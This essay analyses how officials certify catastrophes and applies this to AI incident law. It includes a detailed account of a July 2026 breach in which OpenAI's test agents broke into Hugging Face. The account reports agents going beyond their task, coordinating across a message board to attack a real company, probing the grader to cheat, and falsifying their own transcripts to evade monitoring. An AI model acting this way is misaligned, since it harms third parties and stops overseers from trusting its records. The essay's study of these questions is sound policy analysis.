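A declaration might have helped a smaller group, who had sued in Mississippi because that state allowed more time to file. The 1988 law applied Pennsylvania's two-year limit to them, and the courts dismissed their claims as too late. With a declaration, they could have relied on the longer federal period, although they would have faced the same problem with causation as everyone else.

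Insurers began giving money to evacuated families within days of the accident, without waiting for the NRC or a court. For people who needed a hotel room, this was more useful than a declaration a year later would have been. Insurers eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs.

### Why officials have withheld certificates

The best-supported explanation is that the events fell below the thresholds. The losses in Boston were at most half the minimum required, and the radiation dose at Three Mile Island was a tiny fraction of the dose required. In both cases the official would have had to ignore the law to issue a certificate.

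On Christmas Day 2020 a man blew up his motorhome in Nashville, killing himself and damaging dozens of buildings. The insured losses were probably well above $5 million, but the FBI concluded that he had meant to kill himself and had no broader political aim. If that is right, he was not trying to coerce anyone, so the explosion did not fit the definition of terrorism and the Treasury could not certify it.

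There is little evidence for the popular explanation that officials avoid certifying events because of the cost to the government. Certifying the Boston bombing would have cost the government nothing, because in 2013 federal payments began only once losses exceeded $100 million. After a larger attack that costs insurers less than about $53 billion, the law requires the Treasury to collect 140 percent of what it paid, through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. In the example of the $700 million attack, it would pay out $400 million and later collect $560 million. An official might still decline to certify an attack to avoid imposing the surcharge, but there is no sign that this has happened. A declaration at Three Mile Island would also have cost the NRC little directly, though it would have exposed the owners and insurers to more claims.

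Politics is harder to rule out. The NRC had licensed the plant, and declaring its accident extraordinary would have embarrassed an agency already under attack. The unanimous vote counts against this theory, since two commissioners, Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, often criticised the industry. But politics could have influenced officials earlier, when they chose the thresholds. The nuclear regulator set the 20 rem threshold itself, years before the accident, and a high enough threshold would spare it from having to make an unpopular decision later.

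Each law has also had very few serious candidates for certification, so the lack of certificates does not show that officials are reluctant to certify. But the record shows that they can leave people waiting without an explanation.

### Copying the schemes for AI

TRIA would cover few of the AI disasters that people worry about. *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (Naamane 2025), a GAO statement to Congress, explains why even ordinary cyber attacks may not qualify. A data theft may not be violent or dangerous, ransomware gangs usually want money rather than influence over the government, and the damaged server may be abroad. The extortionist's attack in the invented hospital case would fail the intent test. If an AI agent shut down a power station without instructions, that probably wouldn't qualify either, because the law requires "an individual or individuals" to have committed the act. A terrorist's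 use of a model to attack the grid could qualify, but the model's role would be irrelevant to certification.

The government has not settled on a replacement either. In 2022, GAO recommended that two agencies assess whether catastrophic cyber attacks need a separate federal insurance scheme. As of April 2025, the Treasury had given no date for finishing its assessment. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, written during the 2026 renewal, asks whether a law designed for physical attacks can realistically work for catastrophic cyberterrorism.

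Cristian Trout's 2024 paper *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* is the most direct attempt to adapt nuclear law to AI. He proposed that frontier developers be required to insure themselves against "critical AI occurrences", defined as events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Only the developer would be liable, without proof of fault and up to a limit. In a companion paper, he proposed that the government cover the risks too large for private insurers and charge developers a fee based on how dangerous experts judged their systems to be.

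In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars in ordinary AI cover by 2030. They expect that covering the collapse of critical infrastructure or loss of control over an AI system will require special institutions, perhaps including a mutual insurer owned by developers, new liability rules and a government backstop. They warn that more than 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers, so one defect could produce many claims at once. The contributors include people at insurers and at the developers Anthropic and OpenAI, who understand the problem but might also benefit from a public backstop.

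For ordinary cover, Trout and colleagues want industry bodies to write standard definitions, exclusions and triggers for AI losses. They also want insurers to encourage or require forensic reports before settling major claims. Under such contracts, the insurer decides whether an event meets the definition, and no official declaration is needed. A policyholder who disagrees can go to court or arbitration.

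That would probably also work for a rule that makes developers liable without fault, because a judge can decide in each lawsuit whether the rule applies. It would work badly for a shared fund or a cap on liability. If a faulty model disrupts 300 hospitals and a developer's liability stops at $10 billion per event, someone has to decide whether there was one event or 300. Three hundred judges could give different answers, so a single body would have to decide for every case.

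If Congress gives the job to an official, the British scheme has the better procedure to follow. An insurer or a group of victims should be able to make a request that sets a deadline for the decision, and the official should have to publish reasons and face an appeal after a refusal. Evacuation costs, emergency payments and orders to shut down a model should not depend on the certificate.

The drafters would also have to consider insurance policies outside the new scheme. Trout and colleagues report that insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from existing cover. If those exclusions came to depend on an official certificate, as terrorism exclusions often do, every business that had declined the special cover would lose its insurance for an AI catastrophe once officials certified it.

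## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: who established the facts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and took login credentials, private code and some private data. There were no known deaths or injuries. Statutes tell American officials what to certify after a bombing or a reactor accident, but nobody was responsible for certifying what happened in this breach. Within six weeks, Hugging Face, OpenAI and a few outside researchers had published five accounts of it. Together, these accounts are the fullest example so far of people trying to establish what an AI system did.

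### A victim that did not know its attacker

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion, but wrote, "We do not know which model powered the attacker's agents". It suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

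Hugging Face had started the investigation itself, hired outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. Its main evidence was a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. Staff then used an open-weight model on the company's own machines. The company had not yet worked out whether the breach affected customers' data.

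OpenAI discovered four days later, partly by accident, that it was responsible. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert went off in OpenAI's network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned of its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials.

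That same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) identified the attacker only as an "AI agent framework". OpenAI (2026) announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

Attribution took five days from disclosure, compared with almost five years for the chemical attack on Douma. But OpenAI might have taken much longer to look without the alert on 19 July, which concerned the agents' activity inside its own network. According to OpenAI, that activity played no part in the breach of Hugging Face. Hugging Face had the server's name, but an outsider who had broken into OpenAI could have left the same trace.

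Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July, again on its own initiative. An excerpt in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* gives a total of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which investigators recovered partly from logs the agents had left on an outside computing service. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day, with a peak of 7,677 on 11 July. Hugging Face could therefore describe in detail what the agents had done to its systems, but it had to infer their purpose from what they looked for.

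### OpenAI investigates itself

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The company decided what the report would cover and had access to all of its own records. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the main findings, but OpenAI had hired it "to assist counsel". American courts often let a company withhold work that experts do for its lawyers, so a plaintiff might never see what CrowdStrike wrote.

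According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production systems that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, played a smaller part. Both were running without their usual safeguards because the test, ExploitGym, was supposed to measure how well they could exploit software flaws.

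The most damaging part of the report is its list of missed warnings. In May, agents began leaving each other messages on an internal server. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July, and four days later agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios reported these signals in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

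OpenAI's account is probably most reliable about the missed warnings, because there it makes the kind of damaging admission that the International Court of Justice values. Its more flattering claims need outside confirmation, including its claim that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was also still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave during training and testing, so its account leaves that important question open.

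### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR measures what AI models can do, and Redwood studies how to keep them under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day as OpenAI's report, which they had not seen.

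The researchers explain the terms of their work in unusual detail. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. They agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence.

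The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. The researchers worked from about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, but OpenAI later calculated that these covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. It invited the researchers back twice. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and they had spoken to nine OpenAI researchers. They learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some entries in their own transcripts, so an investigation that ended on schedule would have missed this.

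About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found an improvised message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The researchers found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

Three people could not read so much material, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the breach. They warned that it made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled them deliberately. They did not notice any lies, but were not confident that they would have noticed them. Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model suggests that investigators could do better by bringing a model with no connection to the incident and running it on the developer's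 premises.

The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and how well the company had investigated. A negligence lawsuit would depend heavily on these questions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had itself proposed examining training and planned countermeasures after incidents like this one. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

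A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report posted on an online forum, blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The comparison is fair because manufacturers help the NTSB but cannot edit its reports, whereas OpenAI could cut what the investigators wrote.

Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They praised it for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and thought the exercise set a strong precedent. But they admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and said this had affected some of their decisions about the text. Any investigator who depends on invitations will have the same worry. Their report still contains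 much that embarrasses OpenAI, so the terms probably limited its scope more than they distorted its findings.

### Where the accounts differ

| Account | Who commissioned it | Main records | Who set scope and deadline | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Hugging Face | Its own security logs | Hugging Face | Which model attacked; effect on customers |
| OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI | Its own records and details from Hugging Face | OpenAI | Full extent, which it was still checking on 29 July |
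| Hugging Face's timeline, 27 July | Hugging Face | About 17,600 recovered actions | Hugging Face | The agents' instructions and reasoning |
| OpenAI, 26 August | OpenAI | All its internal records | OpenAI | Its handling of such incidents |
| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | OpenAI | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied | OpenAI set the dates and visits; both sides agreed the questions | Training, safeguards and OpenAI's response |

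Most of the numbers are compatible because they measure different things. Hugging Face counted actions against its systems, while the outside researchers counted the agents involved. Two figures are harder to reconcile. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, but the test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent were impossible to solve in the intended way. If both are right about the same set of tasks, models must have solved some of them in unintended ways.

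The accounts also differ on the agents' motive. Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's timeline, described agents looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, perhaps without regarding this as cheating. In its August report, OpenAI agreed that the agents were looking for solutions, but called it cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents had a way to produce the expected answer but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it.

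The disagreement is smaller than it appears. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol classify why 100 agents joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Many agents wrote that they were doing something unintended, so the suggestion that they might not have known they were cheating looks wrong.

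The agents' motive affects how a developer can prevent similar breaches, though not what Hugging Face lost. If agents are looking for answers, a developer can keep those answers off public websites, but that would not stop agents that are trying to deceive whoever is marking their work.

The most serious conflict is over whether the evidence itself was altered. OpenAI observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions but reported that none had affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. In one small test, a command should have produced the word "REAL" but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". The two reports may describe different logs, but they came out on the same day without explaining the difference, and nobody was responsible for resolving it.

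### The evidence that only OpenAI had

The 2025 framework *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* identifies three kinds of evidence that an investigator needs about an AI agent. Activity logs record the agent's instructions, reasoning and actions, which can show whether it misunderstood its task or whether something it read misled it. System documentation describes how the developer trained and configured the agent, and access to the system lets an investigator test that description. Information about the agent's tools shows what they allowed it to access and whether they worked properly.

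In the Hugging Face case, most of this evidence was in one company's hands:

| Evidence | Who held it | What the outside researchers saw |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of actions on Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | Its published timeline |
| The agents' instructions, reasoning and messages | OpenAI only | Nearly all of it for the main dates |
| Training records | OpenAI only | Outside the agreed scope |
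| The main model itself | OpenAI only | Nothing; they could not query it |
| Records of the internal server the agents used | OpenAI only | Copies that OpenAI supplied |
| Records of outside services the agents used | The services and their customers, with some recovered by Hugging Face | Mostly what appeared in the transcripts |
| Staff responses to earlier alerts | OpenAI only | Outside the agreed scope |

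Hugging Face could have shown on its own that someone had broken in and what they had taken, but not that nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack. That matters because an attack that someone there had ordered would not be a "control incident" under US federal guidance. The public does not have to rely on OpenAI's word alone on this point, because the outside researchers saw the instructions given to the agents. The instructions told them to use only one specified flaw in the target software and warned that they would fail if they used another method.

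Nobody outside OpenAI could reproduce the main model's behaviour, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model. That was a sensible precaution after it had attacked another company, but a scientific panel cannot rerun the events without access to the model. A regulator could require the developer to keep a copy for supervised tests on an isolated machine.

Even full access would not have guaranteed complete evidence. Technical resets had erased some of the agents' activity, and the researchers estimated that their data captured a little over 90 percent of what happened on the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that hosted it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had changed or deleted messages but could not rule it out. A court order to preserve logs would not stop an agent from altering them, so developers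 would have to copy logs continuously to somewhere their agents cannot reach.

### Who could have demanded the records

None of the five accounts came from a body with the legal power to demand OpenAI's records. Several bodies with that power have since taken an interest, but none appears to have published its own findings on the breach by December 2026.

In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. A Senate committee can subpoena documents, but a senator acting alone can only ask for them. Hawley's party will lose control of the committees in January, so the inquiry may depend on whether Democrats want to continue it.

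The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. An official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September, but it had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. The commission can compel companies to produce documents and testimony, but it would use them to decide whether a company had broken the law, which might not require a full account of what happened at Hugging Face.

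Under the AI Act, the EU authorities that OpenAI notified can request a developer's documents and evaluate its models, but they are not required to order an independent investigation. California's officials decided that the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. Members of Congress have since proposed new investigation boards.

No court appears to have ruled on the breach either. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement before knowing who was responsible, but the main American law against computer intrusion generally applies to intentional access, and on the published evidence, nobody at OpenAI intended the breach. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, and OpenAI's list of missed warnings would support its case.

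An Australian parliamentary inquiry is examining an intrusion into the portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the delay in giving notice of it. OpenAI kept that second kind of question out of the METR and Redwood investigation. It notified Hugging Face on the day it found the link, but the outside researchers could not investigate why it had not acted on the earlier warnings. An Australian parliamentary committee can summon witnesses and documents, and the organisation under investigation has no right to edit the committee's report. A committee with that power over OpenAI could have asked the on-call staff why they let the June test continue.

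A committee's evidence would be less useful to someone seeking compensation. Parliamentary privilege largely prevents lawyers from using a witness's testimony to prove a claim in an Australian court, so victims would have to establish many of the same facts again. A committee in Canberra would also struggle to compel testimony from engineers who live in California.

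## Harm thresholds in AI laws and bills, and who applies them

American AI laws and bills set harm thresholds ranging from 10 to 100 deaths, while the EU's AI Act requires a report for a single death. Under the enacted laws, the developer is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies, and it must report itself if it concludes that one does.

### One definition in three states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident": death or injury following unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), death or injury following loss of control of a model, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

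A catastrophic risk is a risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would meet the threshold.

Arnold and Llerena note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act use the same definition, so New York's threshold is now lower than in the early version of its law. The 12 deaths in the invented hospital case would still fall below the threshold. A shared definition should make reports easier to compare, but officials in three states could apply it differently to the same event.

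California developers report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law and authorized the attorney general to seek civil penalties for violations. If a developer decides that an incident does not qualify for reporting, the office may never learn of it, and a court will consider the question only if the attorney general sues. Filing a report does not establish that the model caused the harm or compensate the victims.

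### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither explained which part of the definition the breach did not meet.

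Arnold and Llerena had worked through the definition in July. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm of a sort that the breach did not cause, which leaves deception. To qualify as deception, the breach had to pass three tests:

1. The models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. This was possible, but in July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
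2. It happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. This was arguably true, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company.
3. It demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. This was the hardest to show, since the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that it was unclear whether OpenAI had to report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording Arnold and Llerena quote excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself.

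The case for reporting became stronger sixteen days after the hearing, when METR and Redwood's researchers revealed that agents had falsified some of their own transcripts. That looks a lot like deception to subvert monitoring, although OpenAI reported that its monitors' logs were unaffected. The third test remains difficult, but hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered, which is at least some evidence of increased risk. The question seems closer than Snow's answer suggested, on the facts now public.

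The developer has to answer these questions before it reports, but answering them may require the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, and let officials demand details. A false alarm would do little harm under such a rule, because a report would only bring the event to officials' attention.

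Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the breach, and if he sued OpenAI for failing to report it, a judge could interpret the law differently than Snow did. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company asked in August for a stricter version of SB 53.

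### Europe's lower threshold

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

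The EU's causal wording is looser than California's, and the EU sets no minimum number of victims. Developers of the most capable general models report to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. These providers must report once they have established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, a low standard that suits an early warning. But the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

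A low threshold can still be hard to apply. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out that before a developer can report a breach of fundamental rights, someone has to list the relevant obligations, decide what breaches each one and work out how a breach would appear in the developer's data. "Serious harm" to health has no agreed measure. California's numerical thresholds are much clearer, but they exclude moderate harm. For example, the same paper describes a cyber breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users without causing 50 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

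### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), uses California's numbers and the phrase "materially contribute". The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things: helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available; carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

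These conditions matter as much as the numbers. If a hospital's model recommended the wrong drug dose and killed 200 patients, the developer could argue that none of the three had been met.

The bill also excludes the risk from information that anyone could find in a similar form without using an AI model. Investigators could then check what was publicly available instead of guessing what a criminal could have managed alone. But this could exclude cases where a model did enable the harm. The extortionist in the hospital case might have had every relevant manual for months and still needed a model to turn them into working code.

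The bill's reporting rules are stricter than those in California's law. Loss of control and unauthorised access to weights would have to be reported even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it had occurred. A Commerce Department under secretary would review every developer's report and could require the largest developers to obtain an assessment from a licensed private verifier, who could demand unredacted records. But the bill would not require anyone to publish a finding that a catastrophe had occurred. The under secretary's annual report to Congress would contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

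The bill's emergency powers depend on future harm. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending, even if nobody had died yet. If a model had helped kill 60 people but its developer had since fixed the flaw, the deaths alone would not justify an order.

An order would take effect in two stages:

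1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination, if necessary without warning the developer. The order lasts up to 45 days.
2. **Final order.** The Secretary makes a written finding with facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding.

The developer would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. At the hearing the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order, a standard the bill does not define. No court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on a constitutional claim. A single official could therefore stop a developer from using a model for about six weeks. This would be harsh on an innocent developer, but requiring a court hearing first might delay the order until it was too late to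 protect others.

A federal court in Washington could then review the final order, but could overturn it only if it was "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges would therefore mostly check the Secretary's reasoning rather than decide for themselves how dangerous the model was. The developer would still have more protection than anyone refused a terrorism certificate by the Treasury, because no court can review the Treasury's decisions on those certificates.

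### A shutdown order after ten deaths

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, comes closer to certification because the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to determine, before ordering a shutdown, that a "covered incident" *had occurred*. The announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill does not allow a shutdown order based on that capability alone.

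A covered incident can be conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds require no deaths, such as when a model sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitors or pursues a goal that nobody gave it. The Secretary would act through the cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first limit access or, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, reduce the model's computing power.

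In the hospital case, 12 deaths and $200 million in losses would meet both numerical thresholds. The developer did not intend the model to attack hospitals, but the extortionist did. The phrase "unintended by a developer or operator" could therefore be read to include the attack or exclude it, and the bill does not settle whether a criminal customer is an operator.

The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could rule out the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in such a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents had escaped. A clearer rule would exclude only harm that stays inside the test.

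A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, and the bill doesn't require it to wait for the Secretary's answer. Judges could therefore become involved sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. But the bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's determination, so judges would have to decide how much evidence a finding of ten deaths requires.

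Later investigators may benefit most from the duty to preserve the model's weights and operating records as soon as an order arrives. The Secretary could also subpoena documents and testimony. Defying an emergency order could cost a developer $20 million a day.

If Congress passed both bills as written, they might conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to that procedure. The AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to it. A developer facing a Homeland Security order could argue that the order was invalid because the officials' real concern was future harm.

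Neither the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) nor the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) looked close to becoming law. On 26 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported that the Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the new Congress begins on 3 January, when unfinished bills lapse. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers, which could displace the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, but no new bill text had followed.

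### Leaving the count to a court

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It has no legal force unless a legislature adopts it. It would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm without proof that they had been careless, and they could not argue in defense that the AI model had acted autonomously.

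Harm would count as catastrophic if a model caused at least 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people. These could occur in one event or accumulate over any twelve months across one developer's models. Deaths and injuries are counted separately, so 99 deaths and 499 injuries would not meet either threshold. Harm would also qualify if it included more than $1 billion in property damage over twelve months or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

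Victims or the state's attorney general would sue, and the court would decide whether the harm met the definition as part of deciding who had to pay. No official would certify the harm separately.

| Instrument | Harm threshold | Causal wording | Who decides first | Who can review | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident; lower for some incidents | Materially contribute | Developer | A court, if the attorney general sues | Confidential report to the state; penalties for violations |
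| RAISE Act, New York, and SB 315, Illinois | Same as California | Same as California | Developer | State authorities | Report to the state |
| EU AI Act | One death, or other serious harm | Directly or indirectly leads to | Developer or provider | AI Office or national authorities | Report, and possibly further inquiries |
| FRONTIER Act, reporting | California's numbers; no harm needed for loss of control | Materially contribute | Developer | Commerce Department | Report, and possibly an outside assessment |
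| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Imminent risk of harm on that scale | Materially contribute | Commerce Secretary | The Secretary, then a federal court | Restriction or suspension of the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 10 deaths or $100 million; no harm needed for loss of control | Causes | Homeland Security Secretary | The Secretary; a federal appeals court | Restriction or shutdown; records preserved |
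| ARCH Act | 100 deaths in one event or twelve months, or other large harm | Caused by | Trial court | Appeals courts | Damages without proof of fault; civil penalties |

### 120 deaths in a year

Suppose a flaw in one model leads its agents to break into internet-connected insulin pumps and change their settings without being told to. Each attack affects one person. Ten people a month die of low blood sugar, and after a year investigators trace 120 deaths to altered pumps.

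This is an unsupervised cyberattack, so it fits the FRONTIER Act's list. Whether it crosses the threshold depends on what counts as an incident.

| Rule | Method of counting | Deaths counted | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 in a single incident | Each attack separately | 1 | No |
| More than 50 in a single incident | The whole series as one incident | 120 | Yes |
| At least 100 in twelve months | All deaths in the year | 120 | Yes |
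| At least 100 in twelve months | Same deaths, spread evenly over 15 months | 96 | No |

Neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act has a rule for combining related incidents. The developer would make the first count, and it would have an obvious reason to count the 120 attacks as separate incidents. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials could avoid the question by treating the first attack as a loss of control. In the EU, the first death could require a report.

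The twelve-month rule prevents a developer from splitting a catastrophe into small pieces, but the ARCH Act also adds up deaths from all of one developer's models, even if the causes are unrelated. A developer with a hundred million users could therefore reach 100 deaths even if its model were safer than a small competitor's. That may be acceptable in a law about who should pay, since the large developer also earns more, but it would be a poor basis for declaring that a single catastrophe had occurred.

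The twelve-month rule also makes an individual claim very hard to prove. If one victim's daughter sues under the ARCH Act, she has to prove that the model caused her mother's death and at least 99 of the other 119 deaths. Otherwise the harm does not count as catastrophic and the Act does not apply. She would need medical records from strangers' families, data from the pump makers and logs from the developer.

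The calculation can also work against her. Some people with diabetes die of low blood sugar even when their pumps work. If deaths were five times as common among people with altered pumps as among similar people with working ones, the relative risk would be 5, and the usual formula would put the probability that the model caused any given death at 80 percent. Each of the 120 deaths would then meet the civil standard of more likely than not, but about 24 of the victims would probably have died anyway, leaving about 96 deaths caused by the model.

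The daughter needs to show that the model caused at least 99 of the other 119 deaths, but the expected number is about 95. If the uncertainties in each case are independent, the chance that it caused at least 99 is less than one in four. She could win if the court applied the standard of proof to each death, and lose on the same evidence if it applied the standard to the total. The model bill does not specify which method to use.

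Better evidence about individuals, such as logs showing a lethal dose just before death, could raise the probabilities. The ARCH Act also allows class actions, which would let families share the cost of proof. But if the cases went ahead separately, one jury might count 103 deaths and another 97. A single finding on the number of deaths, binding in every case, would avoid this and leave each family to prove only its own loss. The Act preserves ordinary claims, so a family could still sue for negligence without proving how many other people died.

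### An escalation framework tested on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues designed a different approach, which combines related incidents and does not always wait for deaths. Their framework is for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and has eight criteria that an assessor applies in order:

1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Do existing rules exclude the field, as many do for military uses?
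3. Did the model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
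7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a flaw in other systems?

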